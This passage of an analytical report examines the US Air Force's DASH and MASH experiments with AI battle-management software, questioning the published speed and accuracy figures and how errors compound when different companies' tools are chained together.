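Only Raft has publicly described a specific tool that was probably at DASH 1. Its software took in simulated feeds from radar, chat, voice and data links (networks through which aircraft and other units share information). It identified threats, generated BattleEffects and assigned tasks to friendly aircraft under human oversight. Assigning aircraft goes beyond PAE, so Raft seems to have demonstrated more of the process than the sprint was testing.

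Raft also reported a 99 percent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds, but did not give the number of formations or explain what counted as success. The figure covers only hostile formations, not rescues or resupply missions, where deciding what is desirable may be harder.

The Air Force's photographs of the sprint are dated 8 April, but some press accounts give the wrong date. ExecutiveGov's *Could Microservices Help the Space Force Make Faster, Better Quality Decisions?*, for example, places it in "mid 2025". The mistake probably comes from the Air Force's official account, released on 16 June, which describes the experiment only as "recently held".

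### What the Air Force reported

Cannon gave the results in Henley's official account and called them an initial analysis. He reported four comparisons with the unaided crews, of which only the figure for decision time describes people and software working together.

| Reported result | Whose performance | What the Air Force did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time fell seven-fold | Human-machine team | The times before and after |
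| More than twice as many dilemmas answered as by humans alone | Software | The number of dilemmas |
| Three times as many valid solutions | Software | The number of solutions and the rules for judging them |
| Errors "on par with human error" | Software | Either error rate |

The value of a seven-fold improvement depends on the original time. It could mean a fall from seven minutes to one or from 35 seconds to five. Saving 30 seconds could matter a great deal to a crew facing an incoming missile, even though saving six minutes would make little difference to the drifting ship at noon.

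Some of the improvement may also have come from practice. On the planned schedule, the crews made their unaided decisions on the first day and used the new tools more than a week later, after spending time with the developers. The later scenarios were different but required the same kind of decision. Practice alone seems unlikely to make people seven times faster, so the software probably accounts for most of the improvement. Having a crew try the later scenarios without the software would have given a better estimate of how much it helped.

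Dilemmas are presumably situations that call for a decision. Software cannot answer more of them than a scenario contains, so if it answered more than twice as many as the unaided crews did, and the scenarios contained similar numbers, the crews must have answered fewer than half of those they faced. The organisers intended the scenarios to put people under pressure, and they evidently did. In a quieter fight, where a crew could deal with most problems unaided, the software would have less room to improve on the crew's performance.

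Most of the three-fold increase in valid solutions probably came from answering more dilemmas. Suppose the unaided crews answered 10 dilemmas with one valid BattleEffect each. Cannon's figures imply that the software would have answered at least 21 dilemmas with 30 valid BattleEffects, or fewer than 1.5 per dilemma. If both figures come from the same runs, the software mainly dealt with problems that the crews had not reached, and added few extra options per dilemma.

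"On par" could mean that the software and the crews had similar error rates or similar numbers of errors. If both were wrong in 10 percent of their answers, a crew with 27 valid answers would have three wrong ones, and software with three times as many valid answers would have 81 valid and nine wrong. A crew checking the software's answers would then have three times as many mistakes to catch. If Cannon meant that the numbers of errors were similar, the software's error rate was much lower than the crews', which is a considerably more impressive result.

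Some errors are also more serious than others. If software puts the end of the towing window at 17:50 instead of 18:00, the mistake is small and fairly safe, but recommending an attack on the patrol boat before the rules allow it could start a battle. The Air Force did not say whether its assessors weighted these errors differently.

The published figures cover only part of what the laboratory set out to learn. Cannon gave figures for the software's responses and errors, but none for the assisted crews' accuracy or the number of dilemmas they resolved. The crews' results could be quite different from the software's. A crew might reject a bad recommendation, making the team more accurate than its software, or run out of time to consider a good one, making the team less productive.

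Cannon nevertheless concluded that the software had produced "a more capable human-machine team". The reported speed supports that conclusion if the quality of the crews' decisions held up, and he said more generally that machine support could improve decision quality. The official account contains only anecdotal evidence about the operators' confidence. Battle managers responded positively, and some evidently felt that the tools helped them to process information and made them more confident in their decisions. Henley also reports that the tools needed very little training, which is encouraging for software about a week old, although the operators had helped to refine it.

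The Air Force did not publish the number of crews or trials either. With only one or two crews, an unusually good or bad run could change the averages a lot. The Air Force also did not give separate results for the five tools or say whether Cannon's figures covered all of them. One very fast tool and four ordinary ones could produce the same average as five good ones, but would lead the Air Force to different conclusions about how easily industry could supply such software.

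## DASH 2, summer 2025: matching weapons and other means to a task

The second sprint tested software for Match Effectors, the decision function that takes the BattleEffects from Perceive Actionable Entity and finds the means to achieve them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, Henley (2026) says the software takes the desired effects one at a time and ranks the capabilities best suited to each.

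### From a wanted effect to a ranked list

The Air Force Research Laboratory asked for software that considers which units, platforms or weapons "potentially can and may" achieve an effect. "Can" refers to physical ability and "may" to permission. The software may consider them singly or as a force package, such as a strike aircraft and a jammer that fly together. It has to compare the candidates on several measures, estimate how certain the comparison is, and point out gaps and conflicts.

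The Department of War describes the function more narrowly than the laboratory does, as finding the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. That description fits the fight the crews faced, in which friendly aircraft flew to the enemy's side, bombed or shot down their targets and left. The laboratory's definition also covers means other than weapons, such as a tug for the drifting ship.

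At noon, the crew wants the ship under tow before 18:00, and no friendly unit may enter the missile area. Four vessels might be able to tow the ship. The vessels and all the figures are invented.

| Vessel | Distance and travel time | Free from | Earliest arrival | Chance of a successful tow | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy tug | 60 nautical miles, 5 hours | 12:00 | 17:00 | 80% | Joint first |
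| Destroyer | 50 nautical miles, 2 hours | 13:00 | 15:00 | 60% | Joint first |
| Supply ship | 45 nautical miles, 3 hours | 14:00 | 17:00 | 50% | Third |
| Civilian salvage tug | 96 nautical miles, 8 hours | 12:00 | 20:00 | None, because it arrives too late | Unranked |

The Navy tug is more likely to succeed, but the destroyer would arrive two hours earlier. Neither is better in both respects, so the software ranks neither above the other. The supply ship ranks below both because it arrives no earlier than either and has a lower chance of success. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order. The commander's intent can decide between the tug and the destroyer. For example, if the patrol boat starts to look dangerous, getting the ship moving by 15:00 may be worth the extra risk of failure.

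The crew could also send both vessels. If their failures are independent, both fail only 8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.4), so the pair has a 92 percent chance of success. But the destroyer may also be the best ship to keep the patrol boat away, and good software would flag the conflict when one ship ranks first for two tasks.

The ranking also depends on guesses, such as when the destroyer will finish its present task. If there is a one in four chance that the task will keep it until after 16:00, there is the same chance that it can't arrive in time and should not be on the list. The laboratory wanted the tools to estimate these probabilities and revise them as the situation changed.

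### Effectors from every service

The DASH 2 simulation included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of reconnaissance aircraft such as the RC-135 Rivet Joint. A satellite might do the job without putting an aircraft in danger. Mucheberger thought the function was useful because it could suggest effectors that a crew would not otherwise consider.

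This may be a better argument for the software than speed, since a crew cannot choose an option that nobody thinks of. But Mucheberger also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A battle manager without that training would find it harder to notice when the software suggested an unsuitable satellite or ship.

When an order appeared in the crew's system, the company's tool copied it and ranked the weapons and other means that could carry it out, often giving reasons. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said that the whole process had taken about 10 minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the software. Mohan, another battle manager, said that the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or did not recognise a particular message, which suggested to him that the Air Force should organise its data better.

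### The official results

The Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. The Department of War described the accuracy as "on par with human performance".

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. A program can reach such a number by combining a few lists. For instance, 12 aircraft, 5 weapons and 5 supporting jammers give 300 combinations, many of them nearly the same. The count therefore says little about how many different ideas a crew received. The ranking matters more, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools could order their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. (Whether people can review thousands of options is a separate problem.)

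The 30-fold figure is probably an average that includes less productive tools, rather than a figure for the two most productive ones. If it described only those two, the human-only teams would have produced at least 200 solutions, or ten for each problem, which seems like a lot for people who needed about ten minutes to answer a single order.

Ohlund also said that one company could have raised its share of viable and valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent with a single fix to its algorithm. He said the fix "would have" done this, so the higher figure appears to be an estimate, not the result of another run with a crew. If the company was one of the two with 6,000 solutions, about 1,800 of them were unsound, and the fix would have left fewer than 600. An unsound solution ranked 250th would do much less harm than one ranked first.

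Many of the errors seem to have had the same cause, since one fix could make so much difference. A program that overlooks a factor will overlook it every time, whereas people under pressure make more varied mistakes. Such an error can spoil hundreds of recommendations, but a developer who finds it can correct them all at once.

These figures, like most of those from DASH 1, describe the software's output. The Air Force did not publish how long the assisted crews took to decide or how often they chose well.

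### How the press reached 400 times faster

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS Cross-Functional Team, gave reporters a more cautious account at an Air & Space Forces Association conference in September 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people using traditional methods took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

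Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold figure from these numbers. Sixteen minutes is 960 seconds, so the people produced one plan every 320 seconds. The software produced 1.25 plans every second, or 400 in the time people needed for one. The figure is correct as a comparison of output rates. A crew's wait for a full set of options would be 120 times shorter, at eight seconds instead of 960. The remaining factor of 3.3 arises because the software produced ten plans and the people produced three.

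Other figures from the same sprint give other ratios:

| Comparison | People | Software | Difference in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's statement | Not published | Not published | 16 times |
| Carranza's baseline and the official software time | About 10 minutes | Under 10 seconds | More than 60 times |
| Claude's times for a set of plans | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 times |
| Claude's numbers as a rate of output | 1 plan in 320 seconds | 1.25 plans a second | 400 times |

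Ohlund's figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If the software took less than ten seconds and was 16 times faster, people took less than two minutes and 40 seconds. He may have averaged over easier problems or slower tools. Claude's account also includes the number 16, but as minutes, so Ohlund or Claude may have confused a time with a ratio, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Claude's numbers are approximate too. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he introduces the eight seconds with "I think it was roughly". But ten plans in eight seconds would be 4,500 an hour, which agrees fairly well with the official figure of 6,000.

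### Whether the crews were matching or planning

Breaking Defense describes the task as writing detailed courses of action for striking a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The War Zone describes it as matching platforms and weapons to targets, but still calls the results courses of action. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* says the software both matched effectors and generated courses of action.

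The official documents suggest that the task in DASH 2 was matching. The laboratory's call for proposals specified a partially ordered set of matches between effects and effectors as the main output. In the Department of War's account, Ohlund looked forward to generating courses of action in the next experiment, which suggests that the companies had not done so in DASH 2.

The most likely explanation is loose use of the term "course of action." Carranza, who used the tools, also spoke of finding "the best course of action" when describing the matching task. In ordinary military speech, the term can mean any option open to a commander, but in the Transformational Model it means only a plan with its supporting forces and timing.

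The boundary was also blurred in practice. Mohan said that a difficult task might need different weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. A match that combines all of these already contains part of a plan. Some companies may have gone further than the function required, as Raft seems to have done at DASH 1.

Choosing a tug for the drifting ship is a much smaller job than planning the tug's route, escort and fuel. If Claude's ten "COAs" were mostly matches, his numbers do not support the claim that software wrote complete battle plans 400 times faster than people.

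### How good the recommendations were

Claude said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The official account had said that the software was as accurate as people, and The War Zone contrasted Claude's caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's news release.

Both statements can be true. If people and software each got 30 percent of their answers wrong, the software would be on par with people and many of its plans would still fail. Claude gave no error rate for the human plans in his published remarks. Breaking Defense contrasted his remarks with DASH 1, where the software had made no more mistakes than people, and wrote of getting the error rate "back down". That implies accuracy had declined, but Claude does not make that comparison in the quoted remarks.

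Matching human accuracy may also be a low standard when crews are overloaded. At DASH 3, the Air Force considered only 48 percent of the human options viable, according to the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL, 711th* (2026). Frost told the newspaper that the tools were "not perfect" but that operators found them better than their existing way of working.

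Claude's example of an error was recommending an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The weapon finds its target by detecting heat, but cloud absorbs and scatters infrared radiation, so it may never find the target. The rest of the recommendation could be sound, with a free aircraft, a target within range and a powerful enough warhead. A battle manager who checked only those points would approve it. This is why subtle errors, as Breaking Defense noted, are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

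In the errors Claude described, the weapon and the target both existed, but the software had left out a relevant condition. The War Zone's headline calls these errors "hallucinations", but that term refers to generative AI's tendency to invent things. A simple program with fixed rules can also leave out a condition, and the table of vessels for the drifting ship leaves out the waves. In a heavy sea the destroyer's chance of a successful tow might fall from 60 percent to 20, and its joint first place would be wrong even though every number in the table was right for calm water.

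Some of the faulty plans may have been close to usable. Claude said a person might find that a plan needed "just a little bit more" to become viable. Replacing the infrared weapon with a radar-guided one could be enough, if the aircraft carried one. A plan that a crew can fix in a few seconds is still helpful, but it counts as a failure if plans are scored only as viable or unviable.

Claude blamed the two-week schedule. He said developers had to include all the right factors in their algorithms and had no time to build in "all the checks and balances". Software for real operations would need more coding time.

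This defence is partly fair. A rule against using infrared weapons through cloud is easy to program, so its absence does not show a basic limit of the technology. But there are a great many such rules, and experienced operators may know some that nobody has written down, so more time would help only if developers used it to find them.

The software also has to receive the relevant data. If ShOC-N's staff introduced the weather by hand at DASH 2, a tool that read only the digital feeds would have had no data on the cloud cover, and the experiment would be partly at fault.

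The organisers gave weather more attention in the next sprint, DASH 3. Finney told SIGNAL Media it was a key focus, though he thought it might be difficult to code for. Many of the companies from DASH 2 also took part, according to Claude, so they could apply what they had learned.

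## DASH 3, September 2025: writing whole battle plans

The third sprint moved from choosing forces to planning what they would do. Its decision function, Generate Battle Courses of Action (GBC), takes a match from Match Effectors, such as a tug for a drifting ship, and turns it into a plan that a commander could order people to carry out.

### From a match to a plan

The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its fullest public definition of GBC in 2024, when it invited companies to an earlier one-week sprint. The software receives a principal effect, the units that will achieve it and whatever they have to deliver, such as a bomb or a towline. It then works out which other effects would support the principal one and builds a "web of events" that covers every participant's actions, where each participant ends up and in what condition. The plan has to continue past the target because an aircraft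 that has dropped its bombs still needs fuel to get home and somewhere to land.

The web can contain several paths to the same effect. In Henley's official account of DASH 3, Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each direction has its own risks and needs different support, which might include refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber operations and attacks on air defences. People working by hand might have time to plan only one or two approaches in full, while software can plan many, and the commander can keep several open as the situation develops. To help the commander choose, the laboratory wanted the software to describe each path by its usefulness to the mission, its cost, and its upside and downside risk.

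The number of possible plans grows quickly with each added choice. A bomber with four approaches, three possible tankers and five take-off times has 60, without counting the options for a jammer. When the Air Force Research Laboratory invited proposals for DASH 3, it expected more courses of action than people could sort through manually and suggested presenting them as a hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can each join any number of points, rather than just two. This suits an event that needs several participants at once, such as a tow that needs a tug, a guard ship and sailors on deck.

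The invitation also appears to contain a copying error. One sentence describes GBC as considering which units could achieve an effect and ranking them, which is the job of Match Effectors. The next paragraph describes the planning task correctly, but a company reading quickly could have mistaken DASH 3 for a repeat of the previous sprint.

### A plan for the drifting ship

One DASH 3 problem was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense. The Air Force has not published the details, so the timings here are illustrative. The ship will drift into the missile area at 18:00. The crew has chosen the Navy tug, which can arrive at 17:00 and has an 80 percent chance of towing the ship successfully. The rules of engagement allow jamming from outside the missile area.

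| Time | Action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The tug sets out | It needs five hours to arrive |
| 13:00 | The destroyer sets out, and a reconnaissance aircraft starts watching the patrol boat | The crew gets early warning of an attack |
| 15:00 | The destroyer arrives and takes up a position between the ship and the patrol boat | It protects the ship |
| 16:00 | A tanker refuels the reconnaissance aircraft and a jamming aircraft | Both can stay until the ship is clear |
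| 16:45 | The jamming aircraft starts to jam the coastal radar | The missile crews have more trouble finding the tug |
| 17:00 | The tug arrives, and sailors on the ship's deck secure the line | The tow can begin before 18:00 |
| After the tow begins | The tug takes the ship to port, the destroyer resumes its patrol and the aircraft go home | All the forces finish where the commander can use them again |

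In an alternative path, the destroyer tows instead of guarding. It would try at 15:00, and the tug would try at 17:00 if the destroyer failed. As before, using both vessels raises the chance of a successful tow to 92 percent. But a destroyer towing a ship can hardly manoeuvre against a patrol boat. The better path depends on how dangerous the patrol boat looks at 15:00, so the crew should keep both options open until then.

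The last resort on both paths is to lift the sailors off by helicopter. If that takes 40 minutes, the crew must order it by 17:20, only 20 minutes after the tug arrives. Finding this deadline requires putting the actions in order and working out how long each one takes, because neither the list of desired effects nor the ranking of vessels shows it.

### What the 2024 sprint tried to measure

The September 2024 sprint gave the Air Force some practice with GBC software. Eight industry teams and one from ShOC-N took part, according to Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. Cannon, who led the Cross-Functional Team at the time, said some teams had built a microservice by the end of the week that "made the decision for the human". He thought the results exceeded human ability, but said his team did not yet have good enough data for a final judgement.

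Cannon also said that the assessors judged completeness by checking whether the software had accounted for all the assets from start to finish, and whether it had ignored any good options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". His phrase may be the best public clue to what the Air Force later meant by "viable and tactically valid" at DASH 3. If so, a viable plan is one that the forces could physically carry out, and a tactically valid plan is one that a competent officer might order. This is a guess, because the Air Force has not published its scoring rules.

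The 2024 organisers also asked whether they could measure a plan's utility, cost and risk, but they left this out of the five main questions for DASH 3. Before the sprint, in a statement quoted by The War Zone, Ohlund still looked forward to using machines to "help illuminate risk" and the possible gains and losses. He later said that the tools took account of risk, but the Air Force released no measure of how well they did so. A viable plan can still cost more, or endanger more people, than another that would work equally well.

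### Unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them

DASH 3 involved seven teams and operators from the US, Canada and Britain. It was under way on 24 September 2025, according to a photograph caption by Nesbitt (2025).

Some of the problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or finding new airfields for aircraft whose home base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as the drifting ship and an anomalous electromagnetic signal that the crews had to investigate. Such a signal might come from a new enemy radar, a jammer or a faulty transmitter. A plan to gather intelligence on it has to bring suitable sensors close enough to identify the source without losing them, and perhaps provide an escort in case the source is hostile.

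The crews had an hour. The 20-page briefing package they shared with the software included the chances that particular missiles and jammers would defeat particular targets. The problems covered several domains (the military's term for air, land, sea, space and cyberspace), but most participants had trained mainly for Air Force operations in the air.

Ohlund explained this choice to DefenseScoop in 2026. He said an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but has to prepare the options for the general who does, "like any good staff officer". He wants software to consider every possible effect in every domain so that the right commander gets better options. This is a good reason to test the software on such problems, but it also means that the human crews' results come partly from work they had little preparation for.

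### 97 percent against 48

The Air Force announced initial results on 5 January 2026 in Henley's official account. People typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and the evaluators considered 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. Software took under one minute and accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the combination of forces. Ninety-seven percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid.

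Ohlund also described the software as "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, which does not match the two times. Cutting 19 minutes to less than one saves more than 94 percent, although "up to" should introduce the largest saving. A 90 percent saving would leave one minute and 54 seconds. The 90 percent figure may have come from a different set of problems, included the time an operator spent reading the plan, or been rounded down to be safe.

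It is also unclear whether the human time of 19 minutes was for a single plan or a set of options. A set seems more likely, because at DASH 2 Claude had given 16 minutes as the time for three courses of action. If each set answered one problem, a crew could get through about three problems in its hour.

The percentages give a rough lower limit on the number of plans. If each is a simple share rounded to the nearest whole number, the humans produced at least 21 plans (10 viable out of 21) and the best tool at least 29 (28 out of 29). The totals may have been much larger, especially for the software. With only 29 plans, one more failure would have reduced the best tool's score to 93 percent.

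Ohlund's phrase for the winner, "best in machine-class solutions", refers to one tool rather than a group of the best plans, since he attributed the 97 percent to a particular company's software in an interview with Breaking Defense. The Air Force has not published scores for the other five companies or for the ShOC-N team. The closest thing to a comparison is in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026), where Ohlund speaks of "varying levels" of improvement across the 2025 experiments without separating the tools.

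The missing scores could change the result considerably. At DASH 2, about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid. If the six other tools at DASH 3 scored 70 percent each, the average for all seven would be 74 percent. That would still be well above the human figure, but the Air Force could not expect 97 percent from whichever supplier it chose. The Air Force also compared the best tool with crews in general and did not say how the best crew performed.

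Some later reporting has dropped the qualifiers "up to" and "best" from these figures. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) states that "AI systems" were 90 percent faster than people and reached 97 percent viability. A reader would naturally conclude that every tool performed this well.

### What gave the best tool its lead

Ohlund cautioned Breaking Defense about the comparison because the problems were unfamiliar, some participants were junior, and the weapons data were unclassified approximations. The reporter pointed out that the software had no military education or years in a headquarters either, so the situation was new to both the people and the software. But people often felt overwhelmed by the new information and forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said.

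The winning company had also prepared carefully. According to Ohlund, it had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that its algorithm could use them. Normalising data means putting it into one consistent form. For example, if one spreadsheet gives a missile's range as 100 nautical miles and another gives a target's distance as 150 kilometres, a program that ignores the units might wrongly treat the target as out of range, because 100 nautical miles is about 185 kilometres. Translating the narratives presumably meant turning prose, such as a commander's wish to protect one ship above all others, into priorities that a program could apply.

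The teams at DASH 2 had struggled with the same kind of work. It may explain a good part of the winner's success, although the Air Force has not said how well the other companies prepared their data or whether the best tool also had a better planning algorithm. If data preparation made most of the difference, the other companies could probably catch up quickly, but a better algorithm would be much harder to copy.

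The crews might have benefited from the cleaned data too. Another trial could test this by giving people the winner's tables and a simple way to search them, but no software to write the plans. If their score rose from 48 to, say, 75 percent, forgotten or badly arranged facts would account for more than half of the gap between the crews and the best tool. The Air Force might then get much of the benefit from a good reference tool, which would be cheaper to build and easier to check than one that writes plans.

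In a war, the information would also keep changing. Reports would arrive from different services and allies in different formats, and somebody would have to clean them during the fight. The company at DASH 3 could do much of this work beforehand because the briefing package was short and came early. The software's time of less than a minute presumably excludes this preparation, just as the crews' 19 minutes excludes their reading time.

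A human score of 48 percent is also surprisingly low for professional battle managers. The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the low score, though strict scoring could have contributed. The Air Force has not published a comparable human score for ordinary tasks. If crews had 80 percent of their plans approved for a familiar airstrike, and the best tool again scored 97 percent, its lead would be 17 percentage points instead of 49. The software would then help most with rare and complicated problems, which would still be valuable in a large war.

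### "About 80% solutions"

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a US participant from a squadron that crews radar aircraft, told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. Nguyen began the sprint sceptical about using technology for such difficult decisions, but came to trust the tools more after seeing what they produced.

The 80 percent and the 97 percent measure different things. The 97 percent is the share of one tool's plans that passed the evaluators' test. Nguyen was estimating how much of a good plan some of the outputs contained, and may have been using a different tool. If a program wrote 100 workable plans for the drifting ship that all left out the backup tow, an evaluator could pass all of them and an operator might still call each one an 80 percent solution.

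The remark is harder to reconcile with the score if the missing fifth was essential. A plan without enough fuel for the jamming aircraft is not viable as written, even if the rest is excellent. If the evaluators passed such plans because an operator could easily repair them, then 97 percent of the plans were useful drafts, but fewer were ready to carry out.

A flawed draft could still save time if an officer can fix it quickly. If the software takes one minute and the officer needs five more to add the missing fuel and a backup, the crew has a complete plan in six minutes instead of 19. If the officer needs 18 minutes to find the errors, the crew saves no time. The Air Force did not report how long the operators took to correct the software's plans, or how many of the corrected plans were viable.

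Frost, of the research laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform" people or machines working alone. This is plausible if the software stores the data and a person notices what the software has left out. But the published DASH 3 results compare people working alone with the software's own output, so they do not test Frost's prediction.

### No observed hallucinations

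Ohlund said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" at DASH 3. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs from AI, particularly from large language models. By that definition, even the best tool must have produced some, since 3 percent of its plans failed. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as a plan that included an aircraft or airfield that did not exist.

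The briefing package probably helped to prevent such inventions. A language model without a reliable source for a missile's range may produce a number that only looks plausible. If it has to take the number from a table that people have checked, it has to guess much less. An ordinary program can then compare the finished plan with the table and reject any missile, ship or airfield that is not listed. Breaking Defense describes using a clearly defined, human-verified dataset as a well-attested way to reduce hallucinations.

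The method does not guarantee a sensible plan. Every ship and distance in a plan could match the table while the tug's route still ran through the missile area. Similarly, a check against a list of equipment would not have caught the infrared weapon that software recommended in cloudy weather at DASH 2. A checked dataset can also contain mistakes, and every plan that uses a wrong figure will have the same error.

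Some of the tools may have had little opportunity to hallucinate. Ohlund told Osborn that large language models were one of the techniques used in the 2025 experiments, while another colonel on the team also credited "solid coding" by the companies. A conventional program that only combines items from a list cannot invent a new item. The Air Force has not said how many of the seven tools used language models, so outsiders cannot tell how difficult it was to avoid hallucinations.

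Ohlund still warned that language models might not have learned military jargon and acronyms. "ROE", for instance, means rules of engagement to a battle manager and return on equity to an accountant. A short briefing package can define its abbreviations, but messages from many units during a fight may contain ones that nobody has defined.

### Weather added by hand

Finney had called weather a key focus before the sprint, but Ohlund told Henley afterwards that it "wasn't a primary focus of this experiment". The organisers may have scaled back their plans because of the simulation's limits.

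A planning program can fairly easily handle the airfield closures and delays that staff introduced by hand, because it only has to remove a closed airfield from its list or change an arrival time. Cloud and waves are harder, because cloud may hide a target from one sensor but not another, and rising waves may gradually reduce the chance of a successful tow. DASH 3 therefore may not have tested whether the companies had corrected the infrared error.

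It is unclear from the official account whether staff also put these events into the software's data feed. If they told only the crew, an operator had to enter each closure into the tool or reject every plan that used a closed airfield.

Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, told ClearanceJobs that the Air Force was testing the tools "under realistic conditions", with time pressure, uncertainty and competing priorities. The pressure was realistic, but the weather and weapons data were much less so, and both affect whether a plan would work.

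### Why the tools were not ready for use

Ohlund told Breaking Defense in January 2026 that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational planning staffs or could replace human planners by itself. Frost described the tools to the Dayton Daily News as proofs of concept, but said operators "would love to have them tomorrow". Their enthusiasm is understandable, since the tools can produce a rough plan in under a minute and operators usually need 19. But the tools worked from a fixed briefing package, and in operational use they would also have to handle classified networks, changing data and real weather.

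Ohlund expects the tools to become microservices within a larger command-and-control system. A planning tool in that system would rely on the outputs of Perceive Actionable Entity and Match Effectors, so the Air Force also needed to learn whether different companies' tools could pass results to one another during a fight.

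## MASH, May 2026: joining different companies' tools into one process

MASH tested whether software from several companies could together take a problem from first sighting to finished plan. Crews in Las Vegas used tools in sequence for the three functions from the 2025 experiments. The first tool proposed effects, the second ranked effectors for each effect, and the third wrote the courses of action.

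### Why the Air Force joined the steps

In 2025 each tool did a single task, and none had to rely on another company's output. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media after DASH 3 that generating courses of action was "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". A crew has to make all three decisions before it can send help to the drifting ship, so a very fast tool for one of them may save little time overall. If the whole job takes 50 minutes and writing the plan takes 19 of them, software that writes the plan in one minute would shorten the job only to 32 minutes.

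Running the functions in sequence is also a harder test of the Transformational Model. The model defines each function by its inputs and outputs, so one company's output should serve as the next company's input. If a planning tool kept needing facts that no earlier function produces, the model would have a gap. Organisers could easily miss it in a sprint on one function, because they can supply whatever facts the tool needs.

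### How the orchestrator connects the tools

The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the orchestrator, the government-owned software that carries data from one tool to the next. Each company connects its tool through a common application programming interface (API), a fixed set of rules for how programs request and send data. The companies don't need to see each other's code.

The Air Force has not published the messages that the tools exchanged at MASH, but the model's definitions suggest roughly what they contained. For the drifting ship, the process might run as follows:

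| Step | What the orchestrator sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's tool perceives actionable entities | Positions of the ship, the patrol boat and friendly forces, with the rules of engagement | A BattleEffect: tow the ship, starting between 12:00 and 18:00, without entering the missile area |
| Company B's tool matches effectors | The BattleEffect and a list of available vessels | The Navy tug and the destroyer, joint first, and the supply ship third |
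| Company C's tool generates courses of action | The ranked matches, with data on aircraft, fuel and the coastal radar | A timed plan for each match, including escorts and jamming |
| The operator reviews the plans | The plans, on a single screen | The operator's choice or corrections |

The number of plans can grow quickly. According to Henley, the planning tool works through every ranked pair of effect and effector in turn. If the first tool proposes three effects for the ship (repair, tow and evacuation) and the second finds three candidate effectors for each, the planning tool must write nine plans for one problem.

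Ohlund said the orchestrator lets the companies exchange "data, ontologies and metadata". An ontology is an agreed list of the kinds of things in the data and how they relate, so that every tool treats a tug, for example, as a vessel that can tow. Metadata is information about the data, such as when a report arrived and who sent it. The model already supplies some of this vocabulary. For example, the Match Effectors text on BidNet Direct lists BattleEffects and Effectors among the inputs and "EffectEffectorMatches" among the results.

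An agreed format prevents many misunderstandings but not all. If company A gives the end of the towing window as 18:00 local time and company B's tool reads it as 18:00 Greenwich time, the message passes every format check but the deadline is wrong by hours. Probabilities cause a similar problem. Company B might base an 80 percent chance of a successful tow on past tows, while another company's 80 percent might be little more than a guess. These examples show why the ABMS architecture depended on "rigorous adherence" to API and data standards, as the National Academies committee concluded in 2022.

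MASH may have used a REST API, the type of interface that the Air Force Research Laboratory required for the July 2026 sprint. Programs use a REST API to exchange requests and replies, much as a browser and a website do. Most software companies know how to use one, which helps when they have only days to connect a tool.

A shared interface saves more work as the number of tools grows. With five tools for each function, linking every tool directly to every tool in the next step would take 50 connections. With an orchestrator, each tool needs only one connection, for a total of 15. The Air Force could also replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest, which is what officials mean by "plug-and-play".

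Those 15 tools could form 125 different chains, far more than crews could try in two weeks. Each MASH simulation used three tools from different companies, DefenseScoop reports, but the Air Force has not said which combinations it tried or whether some worked better than others. This matters because Ohlund wants the government to pick the best tool for each function, and the best individual tools may not make the best chain. At DASH 2, for example, two of the tools produced about 300 solutions per problem, and a planning tool that works very well with ten might fail with 300.

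The operator saw one display, which Frost said stayed the same whichever company's software was running in the background. At DASH 1, each team had designed its own. A common display gives the crew less to learn and makes comparisons between tools fairer, because an attractive layout can't make a weak tool look better. But it can also hide the source of a mistake. If a plan sends the wrong vessel, the fault could lie with any of three companies, so the orchestrator needs to record which tool produced each result to help the operator report the problem to the right developer.

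### How an early error passes down the chain

Errors accumulate when tools are linked. Suppose each of the three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Out of 100 problems, the first tool gets 90 right. The second handles 81 of those correctly, and the third handles about 73 of those correctly. More than a quarter of the finished plans are therefore wrong, even though each tool has an error rate of only 10 percent.

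On the same assumptions, each tool would have to be right about 96.5 percent of the time for 90 percent of the finished plans to be right. The best planning tool at DASH 3 scored 97 percent, but at DASH 2 only about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid. If those two tools worked in sequence, about 68 percent of the plans would be right, before counting any errors in the first step.

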